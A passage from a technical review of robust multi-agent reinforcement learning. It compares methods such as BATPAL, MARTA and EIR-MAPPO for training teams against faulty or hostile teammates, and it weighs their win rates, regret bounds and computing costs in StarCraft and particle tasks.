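The comparison measures collisions in Traffic Junction, failures in foraging, captures in SimpleTag and concentrated fire in StarCraft. Concentrated fire is a sign of coordination, but a team can concentrate its fire and still lose. The tests also suited MARTA's purpose because they used malfunctions. EIR-MAPPO trains for a member that works against the team for the whole episode, which the tests did not include.

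In SimpleTag, MADDPG with MARTA also had higher returns than ordinary MADDPG and M3DDPG under the same faults. This fits the earlier evidence that M3DDPG's small imagined deviations prepare agents poorly for an agent that loses control completely, even for one step.

### BATPAL's measure of severity

BATPAL limits how much harm an attacker does, rather than how often a fault occurs, as MARTA does. Kazari and Dán start by observing that a real deviating agent may be broken or may have some goal other than doing the greatest possible harm.

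To compare attackers, Kazari and Dán first train an ordinary team without any disturbance and freeze it. Let $\pi_0$ be this reference team, and let $V_{\max}$ be its return when every member works. One member then follows an attack policy $\sigma$ while the rest keep to $\pi_0$. The lowest return that any such attack can cause is $V_{\min}$. The severity of an attack is the share of this largest loss that it inflicts:

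$$\eta(\sigma)=\frac{V_{\max}-J(\pi_0,\sigma)}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}$$

For the StarCraft map 2s3z, which has two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, the paper uses $V_{\max}=15.3$ and $V_{\min}=4$. An attack that cuts the reference team's return to 12 therefore has a severity of $3.3/11.3$, or about 0.29.

The reference team has to stay fixed because an attack's effect also depends on how the other agents respond. An attack that ruins the reference team may hardly affect a team that has learned to fight with four units.

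BATPAL divides the severity range from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal bands. Kazari and Dán show that every degree of severity is possible, at least in tasks where agents can observe the full state. They mix the member's normal policy with the most harmful one, so that the member follows the harmful policy with probability $\alpha$ at each step. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the reference team's return falls continuously from $V_{\max}$ to $V_{\min}$, so the severity passes through every band. This mixture has the same form as the fault formula in the first section, with $\alpha$ in place of $p$.

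In practice, the bands may not fit every member. Each member has its own $V_{\min}$ by definition, but the paper lists only one value for each task. If one Zealot could never lower the return on 2s3z below 8, for example, its severity on the common scale could not exceed 0.65, and its most severe band would be empty.

### Training against every band

An attacker in a given band tries to do as much harm as possible to the current team, $\pi$. At the same time, it has to keep the reference team's return between the limits of its band, $l$ and $h$. BATPAL combines the two requirements in one objective:

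$$\min_{\sigma}\;J(\pi,\sigma)-\lambda\log\big(J(\pi_0,\sigma)-l\big)-\lambda\log\big(h-J(\pi_0,\sigma)\big)$$

The logarithmic terms become very large as the reference team's return approaches either limit, which discourages the attacker from leaving its band. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of this effect. If an attacker leaves its band anyway, the algorithm stops rewarding it for harm and only moves it back towards the band.

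After preparing the reference team, the algorithm repeats the following steps.

1. Draw a case at random: no attack, or one combination of a victim and a severity band.
2. Play episodes in which the current team faces that attacker.
3. Play further episodes in which the reference team faces the same attacker, to measure its severity.
4. Update the team and the attacker for that band. Also update the belief network, which estimates who is hostile and in which band.

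The belief network works like the one in EIR-MAPPO, which Kazari and Dán describe as the special case with a single band. The additional bands allow finer responses. In the earlier payoff example, an agent could not determine from a two-type estimate when to work alone. BATPAL's types distinguish degrees of damage but do not separate faults from attacks.

If every case in this training is equally likely, fewer than 5% of episodes would have no attacker, because five agents and four bands give 20 kinds of attack and only one case without an attack. A healthy agent that knows only these frequencies would start each episode 94% sure that one of its four teammates is hostile. That belief would usually be wrong in deployment, so the agent would have to correct it from what it observes. BATPAL's teams evidently managed this in StarCraft, since they still won nearly all their undisturbed games.

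### The regret bound

Kazari and Dán prove a bound on a team's regret against a given attacker. If a policy is the best worst-case response to the attackers in band $k$, then its regret against any attacker in that band is at most

$$\frac{k\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})}{K}$$

The proof uses two limits on what a team can earn. No team can earn more than $V_{\max}$ against any attacker. By the definition of the band, the reference team earns at least $V_{\max}-k(V_{\max}-V_{\min})/K$ against every attacker in it. The band's best worst-case policy earns at least as much as the reference team against the worst attacker in the band, so its regret is at most $k(V_{\max}-V_{\min})/K$.

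With $K=4$, the values for 2s3z give the following bounds.

| Band | Severity | Return of the reference team under attack | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 0.25 | 12.48 to 15.30 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 9.65 to 12.48 | 5.65 |
| 3 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 6.83 to 9.65 | 8.48 |
| 4 | 0.75 to 1 | 4.00 to 6.83 | 11.30 |

A single max-min policy for all attackers is the case $K=1$, where the bound is 11.30 even for the mildest attack. Splitting the range therefore gives a much better guarantee against mild attackers but does not improve it against the most severe ones.

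The bound shows that training for a mild band need not be worse than doing nothing, but it doesn't show that the training helps, because the reference team satisfies the bound too. That team has never trained against an attacker, but an attacker in band 1 takes at most 2.83 points from it by definition, so its regret can't exceed 2.83 either.

It also applies to a policy for one known band in a task where agents observe the full state, and it assumes that training finds the exact best policy. The finished BATPAL team has to respond to all bands at once, with partial observations and an uncertain estimate of who is hostile.

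A further theorem guarantees that attackers with different severities behave differently, which is meant to ensure variety in training, but the guaranteed difference is very small. With BATPAL's discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, two attackers at opposite ends of the 2s3z range need to differ only about as much as a fair coin differs from one that lands heads 56% of the time. The actual attackers may differ far more.

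### Results on one StarCraft map

Kazari and Dán compared BATPAL with ordinary MAPPO, EIR-MAPPO, RAP and Gen-Maxmin. Gen-Maxmin trains against a team member that, at each step, takes an action chosen to cause harm with probability 0.5 and otherwise cooperates. The researchers also trained a defender against each attacker and told it the attacker's type.

The table gives the share of games won on 2s3z. None of the methods was trained against the attackers ACT, DYN-1 and DYN-2. ACT only tries to lower the team's reward. The other two also try to look normal, DYN-2 more so than DYN-1.

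| Attacker | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | MAPPO | Informed defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band 1 (mildest) | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Band 2 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Band 3 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Band 4 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| ACT | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| DYN-1 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
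| DYN-2 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

In the mildest band, EIR-MAPPO won fewer games than ordinary MAPPO, which had not trained against attackers. This would be expected if training against the worst attacker can hurt performance against a mild one. But the difference is only about two standard errors, and those standard errors leave out variation between training runs.

BATPAL did better than both in that band, but worse than Gen-Maxmin and RAP. Its advantage appeared from band 2 onwards, where the other methods lost most of their games. BATPAL had trained with the attackers in all four bands, while the other teams first met them in the test, so these rows favour BATPAL.

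The gap between BATPAL and the informed defender was largest for the milder attackers. It was 0.30 in band 1 and 0.39 in band 2, but only 0.13 in band 3 and 0.03 in band 4. The regret bound, by contrast, grows with severity. This difference probably arises because a mild attacker behaves almost normally, so its teammates take longer to identify it, and the bound does not account for that time.

### Mild attackers in other tasks

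The ranking of the methods in the mildest band varied by task. The researchers also used a foraging task with five agents, a particle-world task called Spread in which three agents must cover separate landmarks, and three more StarCraft maps. The table gives win rates for StarCraft and rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 for the other two tasks.

| Task | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | MAPPO |
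|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Spread | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| StarCraft, 10 mixed units (MMM) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| StarCraft, 9 mixed units (1c3s5z) | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.64 | Not reported |
| StarCraft, 11 Marines | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.86 | Not reported |

EIR-MAPPO did better than ordinary MAPPO in foraging and with ten mixed units but worse in Spread, so training for the worst attacker doesn't always make a team worse against a mild one. BATPAL was clearly best in foraging and with nine mixed units, but it came last with eleven Marines. In Spread, BATPAL scored slightly above the informed defender's 0.84, so the informed defender is only an approximate upper limit.

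The results against the three unfamiliar attackers, ACT, DYN-1 and DYN-2, are better evidence for BATPAL. Each attacker appeared in four tasks, and BATPAL scored highest of the five methods in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and attacker. RAP scored highest in the other, against DYN-2 on 2s3z. The paper does not report which team these attackers had trained against. In the study by Li and colleagues, the attackers trained afresh against each finished team. If these three did not, they may have missed BATPAL's particular weaknesses.

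Kazari and Dán also claim that BATPAL almost always beat the other robust methods against the attackers those methods had trained with, but in their results for the four tasks, BATPAL did better in seven of these twelve comparisons and worse in five. In foraging, for example, Gen-Maxmin scored 0.68 against its own attacker, while BATPAL scored 0.38.

### ROMANCE outside its budget

ROMANCE's attackers can take over an agent's action only a few times per game. Kazari and Dán tested already trained ROMANCE models on 2s3z against attackers that control one team member throughout the game. Without an attack, the team won 97% of its games. It won 23% against attackers from the mildest band, and 8%, 7% and 5% against those from bands 2, 3 and 4. Against ACT, DYN-1 and DYN-2, it won between 5% and 7%.

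The researchers call this comparison unfair because ROMANCE does not aim to handle unlimited attacks, but it is still relevant to transfer. ROMANCE was among the better methods in the StarCraft comparison by Lee and colleagues when it faced the attackers it had prepared for, yet training on brief takeovers evidently did not prepare a team for a member that stays hostile. The label "mildest band" describes the damage to Kazari and Dán's reference team, but a ROMANCE team may be much more vulnerable to the same behaviour.

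### What the belief network adds

Kazari and Dán trained several altered versions of BATPAL to find out which parts mattered. The table gives the share of games these teams won on 2s3z against attackers that were new to them.

| Version | ACT | DYN-1 | Gen-Maxmin's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BATPAL | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| No belief network | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Correct type in place of the estimate | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
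| Four fixed attackers in training | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Removing the belief network lowered the team's performance by 14 to 39 percentage points. In Spread, where the reward is scaled from 0 to 1, removing it lowered the reward by 0.11 against ACT and by 0.19 against Gen-Maxmin's attacker, but made no difference against DYN-1.

Surprisingly, giving the team the correct type generally did not help. On 2s3z, the version given the correct type did worse than full BATPAL against all three attackers, and in Spread it did better only against DYN-1. In the study by Li and colleagues, an ideal version that knew the true types performed about as well as the version with estimates. Kazari and Dán explain their result by noting that a type gives only the severity of an attack, not what the attacker does. A team that always receives the correct type may learn one fixed response to it, which fails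 when a new attacker causes the same damage in another way. An estimate changes as the agent observes more, so it may also carry information about the attacker's behaviour.

In the version with four fixed attackers, the attackers differed in how harmful and how noticeable they were but did not adapt to the team during training. The result suggests that variety alone isn't enough. It doesn't show that the severity bands explain BATPAL's advantage, because BATPAL's attackers also kept learning. An experiment with attackers that adapt but have no bands would separate the two explanations.

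More bands usually helped, though unevenly. Against ACT on 2s3z, the team won 16% of games with three bands, 72% with four and 79% with five. With ten mixed units, adding bands made almost no difference. The jump from 16% to 72% is surprisingly large for such a small change in band width. Some of it may be luck, since the paper doesn't report how much these scores varied between training runs.

### Mild attackers are not random faults

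Kazari and Dán give hardware and software errors as one reason why agents deviate from their policies. But every attacker in BATPAL's training, even in the mildest band, learns its behaviour through optimisation. It learns to harm the current team as much as it can within a limit on the damage it may do to the reference team. The attackers in the tests had also all learned their behaviour, and the paper includes no teammate that acts at random, freezes or disappears. By contrast, *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests teams with members missing.

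Random behaviour is not always mild. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, which used the same pairing of armies as 2s3z, a Stalker that acted at random throughout the game did about 84% of the damage of the most harmful policy they trained. Their team and reward scale were different, but if the share is similar for BATPAL's reference team, this random Stalker belongs in band 4, with the worst saboteurs. The regret bound for that band is 11.30 points, the whole range between $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$, so the bands give no stronger guarantee for such a fault than ordinary max-min training does.

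BATPAL's belief network would then have to represent the random Stalker using types it learned only from saboteurs. Whether this works depends on the task. If the healthy units mainly need to fight without the Stalker, the response to a saboteur will probably suit a random teammate too. In a task where a randomly acting partner is still useful, as in RADAR's predator-prey game, the same response could fail to use the partner's help. Testing the trained teams with one random member and one frozen member would show whether it works for these tasks, without any new training.

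## What each kind of training costs

Both kinds of training can make a team perform worse when nothing goes wrong. They can also take longer than ordinary training, and they require the designer to make assumptions about future failures.

### Random faults and nominal performance

Random-fault training has a built-in limit on how much nominal performance it gives up. Suppose a share $q$ of training episodes contain a fault. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy of an ordinary team and $\pi_D$ the policy with the highest average return over this mixture. Let $J_0$ be the return in a healthy episode and $J_f$ the average return in a faulty one. Because $\pi_D$ has at least as high an average as $\pi_0$,

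$$J_0(\pi_0)-J_0(\pi_D)\;\le\;\frac{q}{1-q}\,\big(J_f(\pi_D)-J_f(\pi_0)\big)$$

If the new policy earns 10 points more in faulty episodes and 1% of episodes are faulty, it can lose at most about 0.1 points in healthy ones without lowering the average return. If 20% are faulty, it can lose up to 2.5 points. A designer who injects faults far more often than they occur in reality therefore allows larger losses in healthy episodes. Max-min training sets no limit on these losses, because it optimizes only the worst case, where even the smallest improvement outweighs any loss in healthy episodes.

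The limit assumes that training finds the best policy, so what teams lose in practice still matters. In a rough comparison by Shi and colleagues, a team trained with faults completed 84.1% of episodes when no agent failed, while an ordinary MADDPG team trained without faults completed 87.2%. The two teams had different networks, but both kinds of network performed similarly when trained without faults. The networks therefore probably don't explain the 3.1-point gap, though differences between training runs might. In the StarCraft comparison by Lee and colleagues, teams trained on random disturbances won at least as many undisturbed games as ordinary teams did.

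In MARTA, a Switcher decides when an agent fails, and its penalty per fault, $c$, should control how much performance the team loses when no agent fails. In *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe $c$ as a way to trade fault tolerance against performance. But they trained teams with different penalties and then tested them with faults switched on, so their results can't show how much performance is lost to a low penalty when no agent fails.

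The MARTA team's return also held steady as faults became more common, but this doesn't rule out a large loss in nominal performance, meaning performance without faults. Suppose one team scores −48 at every fault rate, and another scores −30 without faults and −70 with frequent ones. The first is much more robust, but it scores 18 points lower when there are no faults. Mguni and colleagues say that their StarCraft tests check whether MARTA preserves nominal performance, but the returns they report there also come from tests with faults.

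### Adversarial training and nominal performance

Kazari and Dán tested four adversarially trained teams with no attacker present, so their results are much more informative on this point. The table shows win rates for StarCraft and scaled rewards for the other two tasks.

| Task | MAPPO | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | BATPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
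| Spread | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| StarCraft, 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots (2s3z) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| StarCraft, 10 mixed units (MMM) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StarCraft, 9 mixed units (1c3s5z) | Not reported | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| StarCraft, 11 Marines | Not reported | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The scaling makes the foraging losses look larger than they are, because a score of 0 stands for a reward of 0.40 and a score of 1 for a reward of 0.74. EIR-MAPPO's score of 0.59 is a reward of about 0.60, compared with about 0.73 for ordinary MAPPO. That is a loss of 18% in reward, but 39% in scaled score. Gen-Maxmin lost about 8% of the reward and RAP about 12%.

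Part of the difference between tasks comes from how they are scored. A StarCraft team that wins with one badly damaged unit left gets the same credit as one that wins without losses, so the win rate can hide clumsy play. A foraging team that collects less food gets a lower score. Foraging also depends on partners standing next to the same item at the same time, and an agent that distrusts its partner may not go to the item. Distrust should matter less in Spread, where each agent covers its own landmark, and EIR-MAPPO and Gen-Maxmin lost little there. This explanation is plausible, but Kazari and Dán did not test it.

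Some of these losses look more like failed learning than a necessary result of caution. EIR-MAPPO trains with a hostile member in half of its episodes, so $q=1/2$ in the inequality above, and a team with the best possible policy for this mixture cannot lose more in healthy episodes than it gains in attacked ones. In foraging, EIR-MAPPO lost 0.38 on the scaled score in healthy episodes, but its largest advantage over MAPPO against any of the ten attackers was 0.08. Unless some untested attacker would hurt MAPPO far more than these ten did, the training stopped well short of the best policy for its own objective. RAP's result in Spread is even clearer, because it scored below ordinary MAPPO both without an attacker and against all ten attackers. Kazari and Dán had adapted RAP from a method for single agents, which may have contributed.

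BATPAL is evidence that agents can become more robust without losing nominal performance. It was far more robust than MAPPO, and with no attacker present it did at least as well in all four tasks where the researchers tested both, even though healthy teams were rare in its training.

The network that estimates who is hostile probably makes this possible. When Kazari and Dán removed it, the score in Spread without an attacker fell from 1.00 to 0.81. On 2s3z, the win rate, which is a less sensitive measure, fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. A team that can recognise healthy partners does not have to be cautious with them, as the payoff example illustrated. But EIR-MAPPO also has such a network and did badly in foraging, so recognition alone is not enough. Kazari and Dán also do not report how much the scores in the main comparison varied between training runs, so gaps of 0.02 or 0.03 may be due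 to chance.

The comparison shows that a team can become robust in these tasks without losing ordinary performance, though it doesn't prove that this is possible in every task. It also shows that a loss under one method is weak evidence that every method would have the same loss. A trade-off is unavoidable when a team has to commit before it can tell whether a partner is hostile, for example if the first step decides the whole episode.

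### Computing time

Training an attacker takes computing time. Kazari and Dán measured each adversarial method's training time as a multiple of the time ordinary MAPPO needed to converge fully on the same hardware.

| Task | RAP | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | BATPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 1.98 | 2.10 | 2.27 | 2.44 |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.61 | 2.83 |
| StarCraft, MMM | 3.16 | 3.21 | 3.26 | 3.53 |
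| Spread | 3.28 | 3.54 | 3.90 | 4.21 |

Most of the extra time comes from training against attackers at all. BATPAL took only 10% to 19% longer than EIR-MAPPO, which has a single severity band, so using several bands adds comparatively little. All four methods ran for the same number of simulated steps, but the paper does not report how many steps MAPPO needed to converge. The multiples therefore combine longer training with more computation per step. For example, if the adversarial methods ran for twice as many steps as MAPPO, a multiple of 2.4 would mean only 20% more time per step.

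BATPAL limits the computation and time that training takes. All possible victims share one attack network per band, so five agents and four bands need four attack networks instead of 20, and each round of training updates at most one of them. The episodes with the frozen reference team run in parallel with the ordinary training episodes, but they take up half of the parallel simulations and provide no experience for improving the team that will be deployed. The reference team also has to be trained, although it does not have to converge completely.

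More bands require more training. Kazari and Dán counted the training steps a team needed for its average reward over all attackers to reach 90% of the best reward without attacks. On the 2s3z task, the number of steps grew nearly in proportion to the number of cases each agent has to consider, which rises by a quarter when three bands become four. In the other three tasks, the number of steps grew much more slowly.

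Mguni and colleagues call MARTA's extra training time "modest" because the Switcher is a small learner that only chooses one of the agents or none. This reasoning is fair but incomplete, since the harmful version of MARTA must also train the Adversary, for which they use QMIX again. They report no measurement of the extra time, only a single total for their experiments of 80,900 hours on single processor cores, which they do not divide between MARTA and the ordinary teams. Neither the Switcher nor the Adversary runs after training, so the deployed team needs about as much computation as an ordinary one.

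A method can also slow the team's learning. MARTA's average return during training was much lower than ordinary QMIX's in Traffic Junction, but higher than the base algorithm's in the other eleven comparisons, which cover six tasks and two base algorithms. Two of the twelve percentages printed for this measure do not match the values beside them, although the direction is the same.

Random-fault training should take the least computing time, because it needs no attacker network. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses one rule: with probability 30%, an agent picked uniformly at random takes a random legal action. Drawing a few random numbers takes almost no time compared with updating a neural network. But neither Shi and colleagues nor Mguni and colleagues time random-fault training against ordinary training, so its total computing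 time is unknown. If faults are rare, a team may need many more episodes to learn from them, and these could take more computing time than an attacker would.

Network design also affects how much training requires. Shi and colleagues compared their method with a version of MADDPG that uses separate critics. In a team of ten, that version would need 100 critics to cover single failures, and 36 more for each agent to cover every pair of failed teammates. Their method avoids this growth by using one set of critics with an attention layer for all cases, which adds some computation to each update.

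### What the designer has to know

For random-fault training, the designer has to specify how often agents fail, which ones, for how long and what they do meanwhile. The 30% rule above specifies all of this in one line, so the method can run on very little information, but the choices can be arbitrary. In a 60-step episode, the rule produces 18 faulty steps on average, and episodes are almost never fault-free. Few real robots fail that often. Maintenance records can supply better numbers for a machine that has been in service for years, but not for a new one.

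Adversarial training does not need probabilities for particular failures, because the attacker finds the harmful behaviour. The designer instead has to set limits on how many members may be hostile, how often they may act against the team, and what they can observe. Methods that estimate who is hostile do need some probabilities. BATPAL starts with equal probabilities for all of its cases, including the healthy one. MARTA needs a penalty for each fault or a total number of faults, instead of a distribution over when faults happen.

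The number of hostile members is the most expensive of these assumptions. If $m$ of $N$ agents are hostile, the number of possible sets is

$$\binom{N}{m}=\frac{N!}{m!\,(N-m)!}$$

A team of ten has 10 possible single attackers, 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. A team of 20 has 1,140 sets of three. The training has to cover these sets, because losing three healers is a different problem from losing three front-line fighters.

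Random-fault training has the same number of sets to cover but can draw from them in proportion to how likely they are. If each of ten agents fails independently in 1% of episodes, exactly three fail together in about one episode in 8,900. The team gets almost no practice with such episodes, but they are so rare that it hardly needs any. It needs more practice when failures have a common cause, such as a software bug in every agent, or when someone chooses to attack three members at once.

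### Several attackers at once

Kazari and Dán extended BATPAL to several attackers by treating them as one compound agent that sees everything its members see and chooses all of their actions. The severity bands then apply to the group. With ten agents, three attackers and four bands, this gives 480 kinds of attack. Separate bands for each attacker would give 7,680. In principle, training against three attackers also covers attacks by two, because an attack by two members counts as a milder attack by three.

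They trained one such team for three attackers on the StarCraft map with ten mixed units, then tested it with two and three attackers. They left out EIR-MAPPO because it is designed for only one attacker. The table gives the share of games won. Unlike ACT, DYN-1 also tries to look normal.

| Hostile members | Attacker | BATPAL | Gen-Maxmin | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mildest band | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
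| 2 | DYN-1 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 2 | ACT | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 3 | Mildest band | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 3 | DYN-1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | ACT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BATPAL was better in most of these tests, but its protection shrank quickly as the number of attackers rose. Against ACT, the version trained for a single attacker had won 89% of its games on this map. The version trained for three won 32% with two hostile members and none with three. Kazari and Dán attribute the last result to the difficulty of the task. They are probably right, since seven healthy units have to beat an army of ten while three of their own side work against them. But poor defences could also produce a row of zeros. The test did not include a defender that was told exactly which members were hostile, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

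The researchers also don't report the three-attacker version's win rate without an attack or its training time. Preparing for three attackers may therefore reduce the normal win rate or lengthen training much more than preparing for one does.

### Weighing the costs by how often failures occur

A designer can combine nominal performance and robustness by estimating how often each kind of failure will occur. Let $q_f$ be the share of episodes with a random fault and $q_a$ the share with an attack. A policy's expected loss per episode is

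$$L=(1-q_f-q_a)\,\ell_0+q_f\,\ell_f+q_a\,\ell_a$$

where $\ell_0$, $\ell_f$ and $\ell_a$ are its average losses in healthy, faulty and attacked episodes, compared with a perfect score. The better policy is the one with the smaller $L$.

With attacks as the only failure, the choice comes down to a threshold. If robust training costs $d$ points in healthy episodes and gains $g$ points in attacked ones, it pays only when the share of attacked episodes is above

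$$\frac{d}{d+g}$$

The next table applies this to Kazari and Dán's scores, with ACT as the attacker and ordinary MAPPO as the alternative. "Any" means that the robust team is better at every attack rate above zero, and "never" means that it is no better at any rate. The scaling of the scores cancels in the ratio, so it does not affect the results.

| Task | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | BATPAL |
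|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Never | Never | 93% | Any |
| Spread | Never | 28% | Never | Any |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | Any | Any | 9% | Any |
| StarCraft, MMM | 6% | Any | Any | Any |

The thresholds of 6% and 9% rest on nominal differences of only 0.02, so they could easily be zero. The larger thresholds are more informative. In Spread, attacks would have to occur in more than a quarter of all episodes before Gen-Maxmin was worth using.

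The results of Lee and colleagues allow a similar comparison. With QMIX, the team trained on random disturbances had a win rate 2.3 percentage points higher in undisturbed games than the ROMANCE team, which trained against an evolving population of attackers. Against that kind of attacker, the ROMANCE team's win rate was 10.6 points higher. If there are no random faults, the ROMANCE team therefore wins more games overall when attacks occur in more than $2.3/12.9$, or about 18%, of games. This threshold is about 17% if random faults occur in a tenth of all games. The other two base algorithms give thresholds of 15% and 16%. For a team that expects attacks in fewer than one game in ten, random faults were the better preparation in this comparison. WALL did better than both methods in every column, so the result applies to these two methods and not to random and adversarial training in general.

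These calculations treat every lost game as equally bad. If an attack can wreck equipment or injure someone, $g$ is much larger and the threshold is much lower. For example, if robust training costs \$1 in every healthy episode and saves \$10,000 in every attacked one, it saves money overall when more than about one episode in 10,000 is attacked.

Computing time belongs in the same calculation, but the designer pays for it only once, so for a team in long service it can matter less than a small loss in nominal performance. Suppose ordinary training costs \$2,000 and adversarial training costs three times as much. If one episode in 1,000 is attacked and the robust team saves \$500 each time, it saves an average of 50 cents per episode. With no nominal loss, it recovers the additional \$4,000 after 8,000 episodes, which a warehouse might run in a few weeks. With a nominal loss worth 60 cents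 per episode, it would never recover the money.

A designer can estimate fault rates from records, but attack rates are harder to estimate because an enemy may attack more often once it finds that attacks work. The designer may only be able to give a range. Expected loss changes linearly with the attack rate, so two policies only need to be compared at the ends of that range. For example, if attacks might occur in anything from 0% to 5% of episodes, a policy that is better at both 0% and 5% is better everywhere between. If each policy is better at one end, the choice depends on the true rate, and a better estimate of that rate helps more than further tuning either team.
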